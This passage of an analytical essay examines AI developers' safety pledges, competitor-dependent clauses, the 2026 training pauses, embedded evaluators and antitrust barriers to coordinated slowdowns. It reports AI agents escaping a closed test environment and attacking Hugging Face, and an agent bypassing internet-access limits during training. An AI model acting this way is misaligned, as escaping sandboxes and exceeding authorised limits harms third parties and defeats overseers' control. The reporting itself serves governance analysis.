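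Membership in the Forum could still have helped, through its working groups and technical reports. But if it made companies more open in general, members should also do well on other measures of openness. The five members in the 2025 transparency index ranked in the middle, below IBM, which wasn't a member when Wang and colleagues scored it.

### What happened when programmers read a code

An experiment can avoid these problems, because the people who see a code and the people who don't should otherwise be alike. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill ran one in 2018 with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked what they would do in 11 short stories that each contained an ethical problem. They told one group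 to consider the ACM code when deciding, and gave the control group no such instruction.

The researchers found no effect. People who had been pointed to the code made much the same decisions as people who hadn't.

This result suggests that a list of principles won't change behaviour by itself. It applies most directly to texts such as the Dumfries House Principles, which come with no checks or penalties. The participants faced none of the commercial pressure that developers face in a race. If a code didn't change their answers when they had nothing to lose by being ethical, it seems unlikely to do so when a product launch depends on the answer.

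McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's experiment has clear limits, though. The participants answered questions about imaginary cases, and many may already have known the decent answer, leaving the code little to add. With 168 participants in total, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. And it tested a single encounter with a code, so it is much better evidence about the effect of reading a code than about the effect of enforcing one. A company that adopts a code can train its staff in it for years, put its requirements into the release process and dismiss people who ignore them.

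### Whether harm fell

None of the compliance studies measures harm. Measuring it would be difficult even for a pledge with a narrow aim, such as the 2024 election accord. Twenty technology companies signed the accord at the Munich Security Conference that February, and the number later grew to 27. The signatories made eight commitments to fight deceptive AI content in that year's elections, including work on tracing where images came from and detecting fakes.

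The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, reviewed the companies' progress in 2025. Many had described real steps, such as labels for AI-generated images. But the accord did not require regular reports or independent checks of their claims, and the companies gave little evidence of how well their measures had worked.

Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms that year. The accord may have helped keep that share low, but there are other possible explanations. Fact-checkers may have missed some fakes. People who wanted to mislead voters could still use old photographs and ordinary editing, and the original fears may have been exaggerated. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often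 similar fakes spread on platforms whose owners had not signed.

Even with good data, it would take a very long time to learn whether pledges prevent the disasters that worry AI developers most. Suppose each of ten companies has a 4% chance every year that somebody steals its most dangerous model, and that keeping a security pledge halves the chance. Over five years we would expect two thefts without the pledge and one with it. Luck alone would often produce a difference that small, so counting thefts wouldn't show whether the pledge had worked. Researchers would have to test the defences directly, for example by hiring people to try to break in, and the companies would have to let them.

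## Whether promises hold when a rival moves

Most of the promises that researchers have scored require little sacrifice to keep. The most demanding one was probably Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its duty to delay a model now depends on what its competitors are doing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had similar clauses.

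### Three clauses that depend on competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards in an area such as biology or hacking if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model that is dangerous in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety."

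Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The February 2025 version presents some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The stated reason is that some protections benefit society much less if only one company has them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

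- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

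The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

| Company | When it may do less | Limits on how much less |
|---|---|---|
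| OpenAI | A rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No detailed conditions |
| Anthropic | It has no significant lead, and it lacks strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe | It keeps a separate list of protections that it plans whatever others do, and publishes how far they fall short of what it recommends for the industry |

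Applying Anthropic's clauses also requires a lot of information about other companies. According to the policy, in many cases Anthropic "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence, so when information is lacking, the clauses favour going ahead.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It says that if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which adds that the board approved the change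 unanimously. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the protections that the old policy would eventually have required, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic says it could have defined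 those later protections loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

That last point deserves some credit, because a quiet redefinition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice. But Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen". No rival had forced it to choose between its pledge and its competitive position. The expectation of a race was enough to prompt the change, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* notes that Anthropic was also under pressure from the Pentagon, which was threatening that same week to end contracts with the company in a dispute over military use of its models.

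It is doubtful that a lone pause would leave the world less safe. In Gan's model, a developer that slows alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. But the model treats developers as equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on the more careful company being the one that stops. If Anthropic is right that it is more careful than its rivals, which every developer has a reason to believe about itself, its absence would do more harm than the model allows.

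### How one company's retreat excuses another's

Suppose four developers have safeguards that rate 90 out of 100, and a fifth releases a highly capable model with safeguards that rate 40. OpenAI may lower its safeguards to 41 if it can defend the claim that its other conditions are met. Anthropic can no longer say that all its competitors are safe, so its promise to wait until it matches them no longer applies. Google can point out that the field has not adopted similar protections. All three can do less without breaking their own rules, and once one does, the others can cite two companies instead of one.

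OpenAI's requirement to stay above the company it cites does limit the decline. If every developer had adopted it, the decline would stop just above 40, but the least careful company would still have set the standard for everyone.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because the careless release has already raised the baseline. If that release raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and OpenAI's lower safeguards would add another 0.2 percentage points, OpenAI might call the addition not meaningful because it is only about 7% of the new baseline, though it is 20% of the original one. Five companies that each reasoned this way would together add a full percentage point.

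The reasoning behind these clauses is fairly good for misuse but poor for accidents. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least protected model available, so strict safeguards on a second model achieve less. But if OpenAI's own agents escape from a test, the danger they pose adds to any danger from a rival's escaped agents. The events that led developers to slow down in 2026 were mostly accidents of this kind.

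### July to December 2026

In July, around 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight, a law firm, calls it the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also breached real systems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

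OpenAI slowed down first. In early August it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

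OpenAI stopped again in late September, this time suspending other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed limits on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users authorised.

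Anthropic's six-week delay came next, but no incident prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued, that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models, and that it limited its staff's use of one model during testing.

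| Month | What companies held back | What companies released |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some work on Astra, two weeks of training for release, its largest planned run. Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations, riskier training environments | Meta: Muse Glimmer (10 August). xAI: Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) and Opus 5.5 (22 September). OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers (3 September) |
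| October | Anthropic: its prospectus discloses a delay to pretraining | Google: first of four Gemini 4 models |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining, and general release of some models | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). Google: Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |
| December | Anthropic: the pretraining delay continues | |

Hindustan Times reported the Meta release, and 9to5Mac reported xAI's. The Gemini 4 dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is partisan but specific on this point. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Amodei gives the same development as a reason to slow down.

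### Whether anyone followed

No company in this sequence clearly slowed because a rival had. Anthropic's August pauses came within weeks of OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own breaches to deal with. After OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, Google released four new models. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with its proposal to limit superintelligence, but did not announce a matching delay.

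The proposal still suggests that caution hurt OpenAI's competitive position, since the company would otherwise have little need for such a scheme. OpenAI wrote that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report. The company therefore wants every developer to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies don't lose business to less cautious ones. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor what their systems do. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and it has published figures for its own models.

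No company gave a joint code as the reason for its pause. OpenAI's pause came before the White House accord. Anthropic's delay became public after the accord, but Amodei presents it as a first step towards his own five principles for legislation. The rule with the clearest effect was a single company's, OpenAI's framework, which limits development as well as release at the Critical level. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out that level. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

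OpenAI had less success with another part of the same document. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, and two weeks later it classed Astra as Critical.

Anthropic's competitor clauses don't seem to explain its delay either. METR reported in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this probably put Anthropic past its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the clauses about highly capable models apply. But Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months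 apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up. It would be just as hard to show that every rival was safe.

In April, Anthropic added a sentence about pausing in other circumstances, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. That wording permits a pause without promising one. Anthropic weakened its written duty in February, then in November did more than the weaker duty seems to have required. This is to the company's credit, but rivals can't plan around a pause that Anthropic may not make. From the old pledge, other developers could at least tell in advance what Anthropic would do.

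### Embedded evaluators in practice

One promise did spread. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI soon promised the same. This promise was unusually easy to match because it requires no coordination between competitors, as Holland & Knight points out, and because a company can admit evaluators without slowing any product.

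The two companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, and on 15 October it announced terms with three tiers of access.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Whether they can publish | Who has it |
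|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for one narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require some redactions | No evaluator named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | As in the second tier | Six employees of METR |

The six METR employees have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French report, explains that Anthropic worries about sharing architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally share such details when an assessment needs them. It can't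 veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly disagree with those redactions.

These terms are better than critics might have expected. They partly address the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can check its training delay, because METR's staff were inside the company when the original start date passed. If training had begun early, they could probably have found out, and Anthropic could not simply have forbidden them to report it.

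Six evaluators are a great improvement on none, but too few to examine a whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, calls it a pilot in the same article. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. The evaluators' independence is also open to question, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

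METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research shows some of what deep access can produce. It came from a separate, months-long investigation in which METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. The public learned that progress had roughly doubled, which surprised many people, including some at METR. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. A legislator deciding whether a speed limit was urgent would have wanted to read those parts.

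There is less evidence that OpenAI kept its side of the promise. In mid-October, TechCrunch still described the access as something OpenAI had promised to introduce, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Mowshowitz later complained about incomplete access, but he was criticizing the laboratories in general. By then, Anthropic had published terms that outsiders could compare with its promise.

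Evaluators could in principle make the competitor clauses work by supplying the "strong evidence" about rivals that Anthropic's policy asks for. This would be difficult under the present terms, because METR's team at Anthropic works apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. A rival would have to rely on what METR published after redactions. For the clauses to work, every leading company would need to host a similar team and let it report at least a few plain facts, such as whether a large training run had started.

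### How much the pauses cost

In 2026 two developers each slowed down alone, which no developer would do in a pure prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI suspended training of its best models while its competitors kept releasing theirs, and gave up a flagship release planned for October. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the payoffs in the original table.

The simplest explanation is that an incident changes the incentives of the company that had it. After its agents attacked another business, OpenAI faced lawsuits, investigations and customers who might wonder what the agents would do next. Moving fast was then a bad choice for it, whatever Google or Anthropic did. On this view, the pauses are evidence that developers will fix faults they can no longer ignore, but fairly weak evidence that they would slow down to prevent a disaster.

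The pauses were also short. OpenAI's August pause on training for release lasted two weeks, and GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September. The September suspension might have set OpenAI back more, but OpenAI gave no end date for it at the time, so its length is hard for outsiders to judge.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence against the pessimists because no incident forced it. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. If its research really is moving twice as fast as last year, stopping all of it for six weeks would lose as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have a year earlier. The actual loss must be smaller, since much of the research continued.

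Tech Trenches makes the sceptical case well. It points out that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. "What sells this quarter arrived on schedule", it says. It also objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume. The point about release dates is true but slightly unfair, because a model that starts training in January instead of November would probably reach customers later in 2027, so most of the cost would not show up in this year's sales. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though buying by index funds contributed to the rise.

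Anthropic's wider record is just as mixed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, listed what he sees as the company's retreats, including the new scaling policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating its own research. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, including the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biology questions and the dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, who discusses both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The two lists are compatible, because Anthropic has been willing to delay particular models while still investing as heavily as a company that intends to stay ahead.

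A harder test is due in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. By then Google will have had two months or more to build on Gemini 4, and Anthropic will lose more of its position with each further week of delay. Extending the delay anyway would be the clearest case so far of a developer keeping a promise as a rival pulled ahead. If Anthropic starts training on time, outsiders will want to know whether METR's staff agree that the work was finished.

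Even a long delay by Anthropic would leave the other developers free to continue. Each pause in 2026 was one company's own decision, and no two developers announced that they would each slow down if the other did too. Competition is an obvious reason, but legal obstacles may be another. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

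## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Under American antitrust law, any developer can lawfully slow down by itself, but two developers that agree to slow down may have formed an illegal cartel. This is a problem for any code of conduct meant to restrain a race, because a developer has more reason to be careful when it knows its rivals will be careful too.

### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

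Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because read literally it would ban almost every contract. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. Two developers that each delay a model for their own reasons haven't made one, even if they announce the delays in the same week. However, an agreement needn't be in writing, and a court can infer one from what rivals say and do.

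Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without considering any justification. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, usually in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
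3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

Suppose OpenAI and Google agree that neither will release a more capable model for six months. If a court condemns the agreement outright as a limit on output, the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits, but under the rule of reason they can at least make that argument.

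The ancillary restraints doctrine can move a restriction into the more lenient category. The restriction must be subordinate to a lawful joint project and reasonably necessary for it, as Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* explains. Suppose two developers build a shared laboratory to test models for biological risk and agree not to release a model while the laboratory is testing it. If a test takes three weeks, a three-week delay is reasonably necessary for the project, but a promise to release nothing for a year is not, even if it appears in the same contract.

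According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that the doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophic risk. That seems right for the shared laboratory, but a pause without a joint project would not qualify, because the doctrine covers only restraints that are ancillary to such a project.

Companies that break section 1 owe private plaintiffs three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest cartels as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. Even an investigation that finds no violation can take years and require millions of pages of documents.

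### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society defended the rule by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and put the public at risk. Supporters of a pacing agreement make much the same argument about AI.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. A court applying the rule of reason can therefore ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is a good thing. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services, because it thought doing so would amount to repealing the Act.

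A developer that defended an agreement to slow down by telling a court that racing is dangerous would be repeating the argument that lost. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But Felstead doesn't expect them to accept that competition itself is too dangerous in one industry.

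The 1978 decision leaves some room for codes, because the Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition among professionals. A developer could argue that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, so common tests help them compare products. A court can consider this argument because it is about making competition work better. It supports shared tests much more than it supports a limit on what developers may build.

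AI developers might also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. The Court still struck down the limits. Developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each can build a model without the others.

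### Four kinds of cooperation, from least to most risky

| Cooperation | Example | How a court would probably judge it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Google warns OpenAI about a way past a model's safeguards | Rule of reason | Low |
| Common test standards | Developers agree how to test for biological risk | Rule of reason | Fairly low, if the process is open and fair |
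| Expelling or boycotting a member | Cloud companies refuse to serve a careless developer | Depends on what the developer loses | Moderate for expulsion, high for a boycott |
| Agreeing on release dates or a capability cap | Developers promise not to exceed a set test score | Probably condemned outright | Very high |

The Justice Department and the FTC largely settled whether companies may share information about cyber threats in a 2014 statement. They considered a properly designed exchange unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies shared technical material, such as signs of an attack and defenses against it, but not prices, output or business plans. Congress went further in 2015 and passed a ten-year antitrust exemption for such exchanges. Mondaq points out in a separate article that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities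 or release dates.

Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share in 2025 resembles this technical material. Warnings about dangerous new capabilities are more sensitive. If Anthropic tells Google that an unreleased model can break into banks, Google also learns how far ahead Anthropic is. Knowing a rival's position can make restraint easier, but cartels also need this kind of information. In April the acting head of the Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, said his staff discussed information-sharing among AI companies every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

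The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and common standards. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses instead of three times as much. The shared testing laboratory could qualify, but a pacing agreement would not, because the Act excludes most restrictions on what participants sell or what other research they do.

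The Act also protects organisations that write standards, but not the companies that take part in them, so this protection wouldn't extend to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as members of the standards body they are planning. Established companies can abuse such a body to keep out competitors. Makers of steel electrical conduit did this when they packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down a rival plastic product, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them. An AI standard that only models with secret weights could pass might raise similar questions, since it would exclude developers like Mistral AI that let anyone download their models' weights.

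Expulsion is riskier because it is meant to hurt a competitor. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a stationery shop as automatically illegal. It said a plaintiff would first have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential for competing. The Frontier Model Forum could probably remove a careless member under that test, because the member could still build and sell models without the Forum's reports.

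A boycott would be much harder to defend. If Microsoft, Google and Amazon agreed not to rent computing power to an expelled developer, they might put it out of business. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild inspected the shops, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. The Court counted this private enforcement against the guild. An industry body with similar powers over AI developers would be more effective than one without them, but also more open to antitrust challenge.

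### The design of a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a detailed scheme for coordinated pauses, which Felstead uses to show how legal risk depends on the design. Suppose one developer's model fails a test for dangerous hacking skills. The developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They resume when someone finds a way to make the capability safe.

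Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. A contract between developers that obliges them to pause is far riskier, because they have promised one another to limit supply. He considers it easier to defend an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells all of them when to pause. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's product.

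Two recent cases about casino hotels suggest that courts could disagree about how to treat the auditor. In both, guests accused rival hotels of conspiring through shared pricing software. A federal appeals court revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026, partly because the hotels had allegedly given the software company current private data. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case a year earlier, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The allegations differed somewhat, so the cases don't give developers a clear rule. An auditor would be less like the software company in the Atlantic City case if it kept each developer's data from the others.

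More generally, Felstead explains that the clear commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that there was an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute but would do little to restrain a race.

Even an offer to slow down can be legally risky. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a coupon publisher whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only rival. The FTC didn't have to show that the rival had accepted. A public statement that "we will pause if you do" could lead developers in an assurance game to choose caution, but a regulator who saw the pause as a cartel might treat the statement as an invitation to collude.

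### Amodei's waiver and the officials' replies

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The Indian Express reports that he didn't think the three needed a waiver to talk about safety.

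Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have had different conversations in mind. Engineers can compare test methods without a waiver, but Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate on how fast they advance. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations.

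Current and former enforcers from both parties were unenthusiastic. Mondaq collected four responses:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a version of the complaint that large companies want rules to keep out small ones.
- Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law could accommodate safety work. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model.
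- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous or defective products and contained no exemption for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety.

These replies are reassuring about joint safety work, but they don't show that a joint slowdown would be legal. Kanter's point addresses worries about defective products, not Amodei's worry that a company that slows down alone will lose its place to one that doesn't. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and some companies would surely welcome one for commercial reasons. But the legal risk Amodei describes is real whatever his motives.

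The word "waiver" also hides an important difference between legal routes, because most officials can promise only not to sue.

| Route | Who grants it | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The department explains whether it currently intends to sue; states and customers still can |
| General guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Much the same, for whole categories of cooperation |
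| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president, with legal safeguards | Government and private antitrust claims over conduct covered by the agreement |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Whatever claims Congress chooses |
| Compulsory slowdown | Congress | Companies obey a law, so they need no agreement |

Companies can describe a plan to the US Department of Justice before carrying it out and ask for its view in a business review letter. The department revived the practice in August, according to *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026). A favourable letter seems quite plausible for a shared testing programme but unlikely for a cap on capabilities. Even with a letter, customers could still sue over a cap.

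The Defense Production Act comes closer to what Amodei asked for. It lets the president sponsor an agreement among competitors after finding a possible direct threat to national defence, and the government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the president would have to want a slowdown, and Trump has promised not to put the brakes on AI. Informal approval, such as a White House ceremony, would not protect AI developers. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices were not immune just because officials had known of their plan and tacitly approved it.

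In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, given the engineers' case. The Chamber published only selected answers and no tally, so they give only a rough idea of expert opinion.

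That guidance is still missing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began work on new ones in February 2026. Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia have urged the agencies not to make exceptions for particular industries. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. But the guidance it issued on 3 December concerns how prosecutors assess compliance programmes inside AI companies, according to *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (Eslinger, 2026). The department doesn't appear to have told rivals what they may agree on.

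### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's essay. According to Huamani (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

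The plaintiffs have a plausible legal theory but rather weak facts. The executives endorsed an idea without publicly agreeing on dates, limits or a rate of progress. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter in which AI employees asked the government for help, but rivals may lawfully lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition.

The subscribers also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. A federal judge recently dismissed a consumer case against Google because the plaintiffs had no evidence that search engines would have been better without Google's alleged conduct. AI subscribers could have the same difficulty, since Anthropic and Google both released new models within weeks of the alleged agreement. The developers' best defence is this lack of coordination, which disappoints supporters of pacing.

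If the subscribers won, the damages could be large but affordable for the companies. Suppose 10 million people paid $20 a month and the agreement made each subscription worth 5% less for a year. Together they would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million.

### Car makers that agreed not to do better

The European Commission's case against German car makers shows that rivals can also use cooperation to hold down safety or environmental standards. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss technology that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. From 2009 to 2014, they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel before a refill. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

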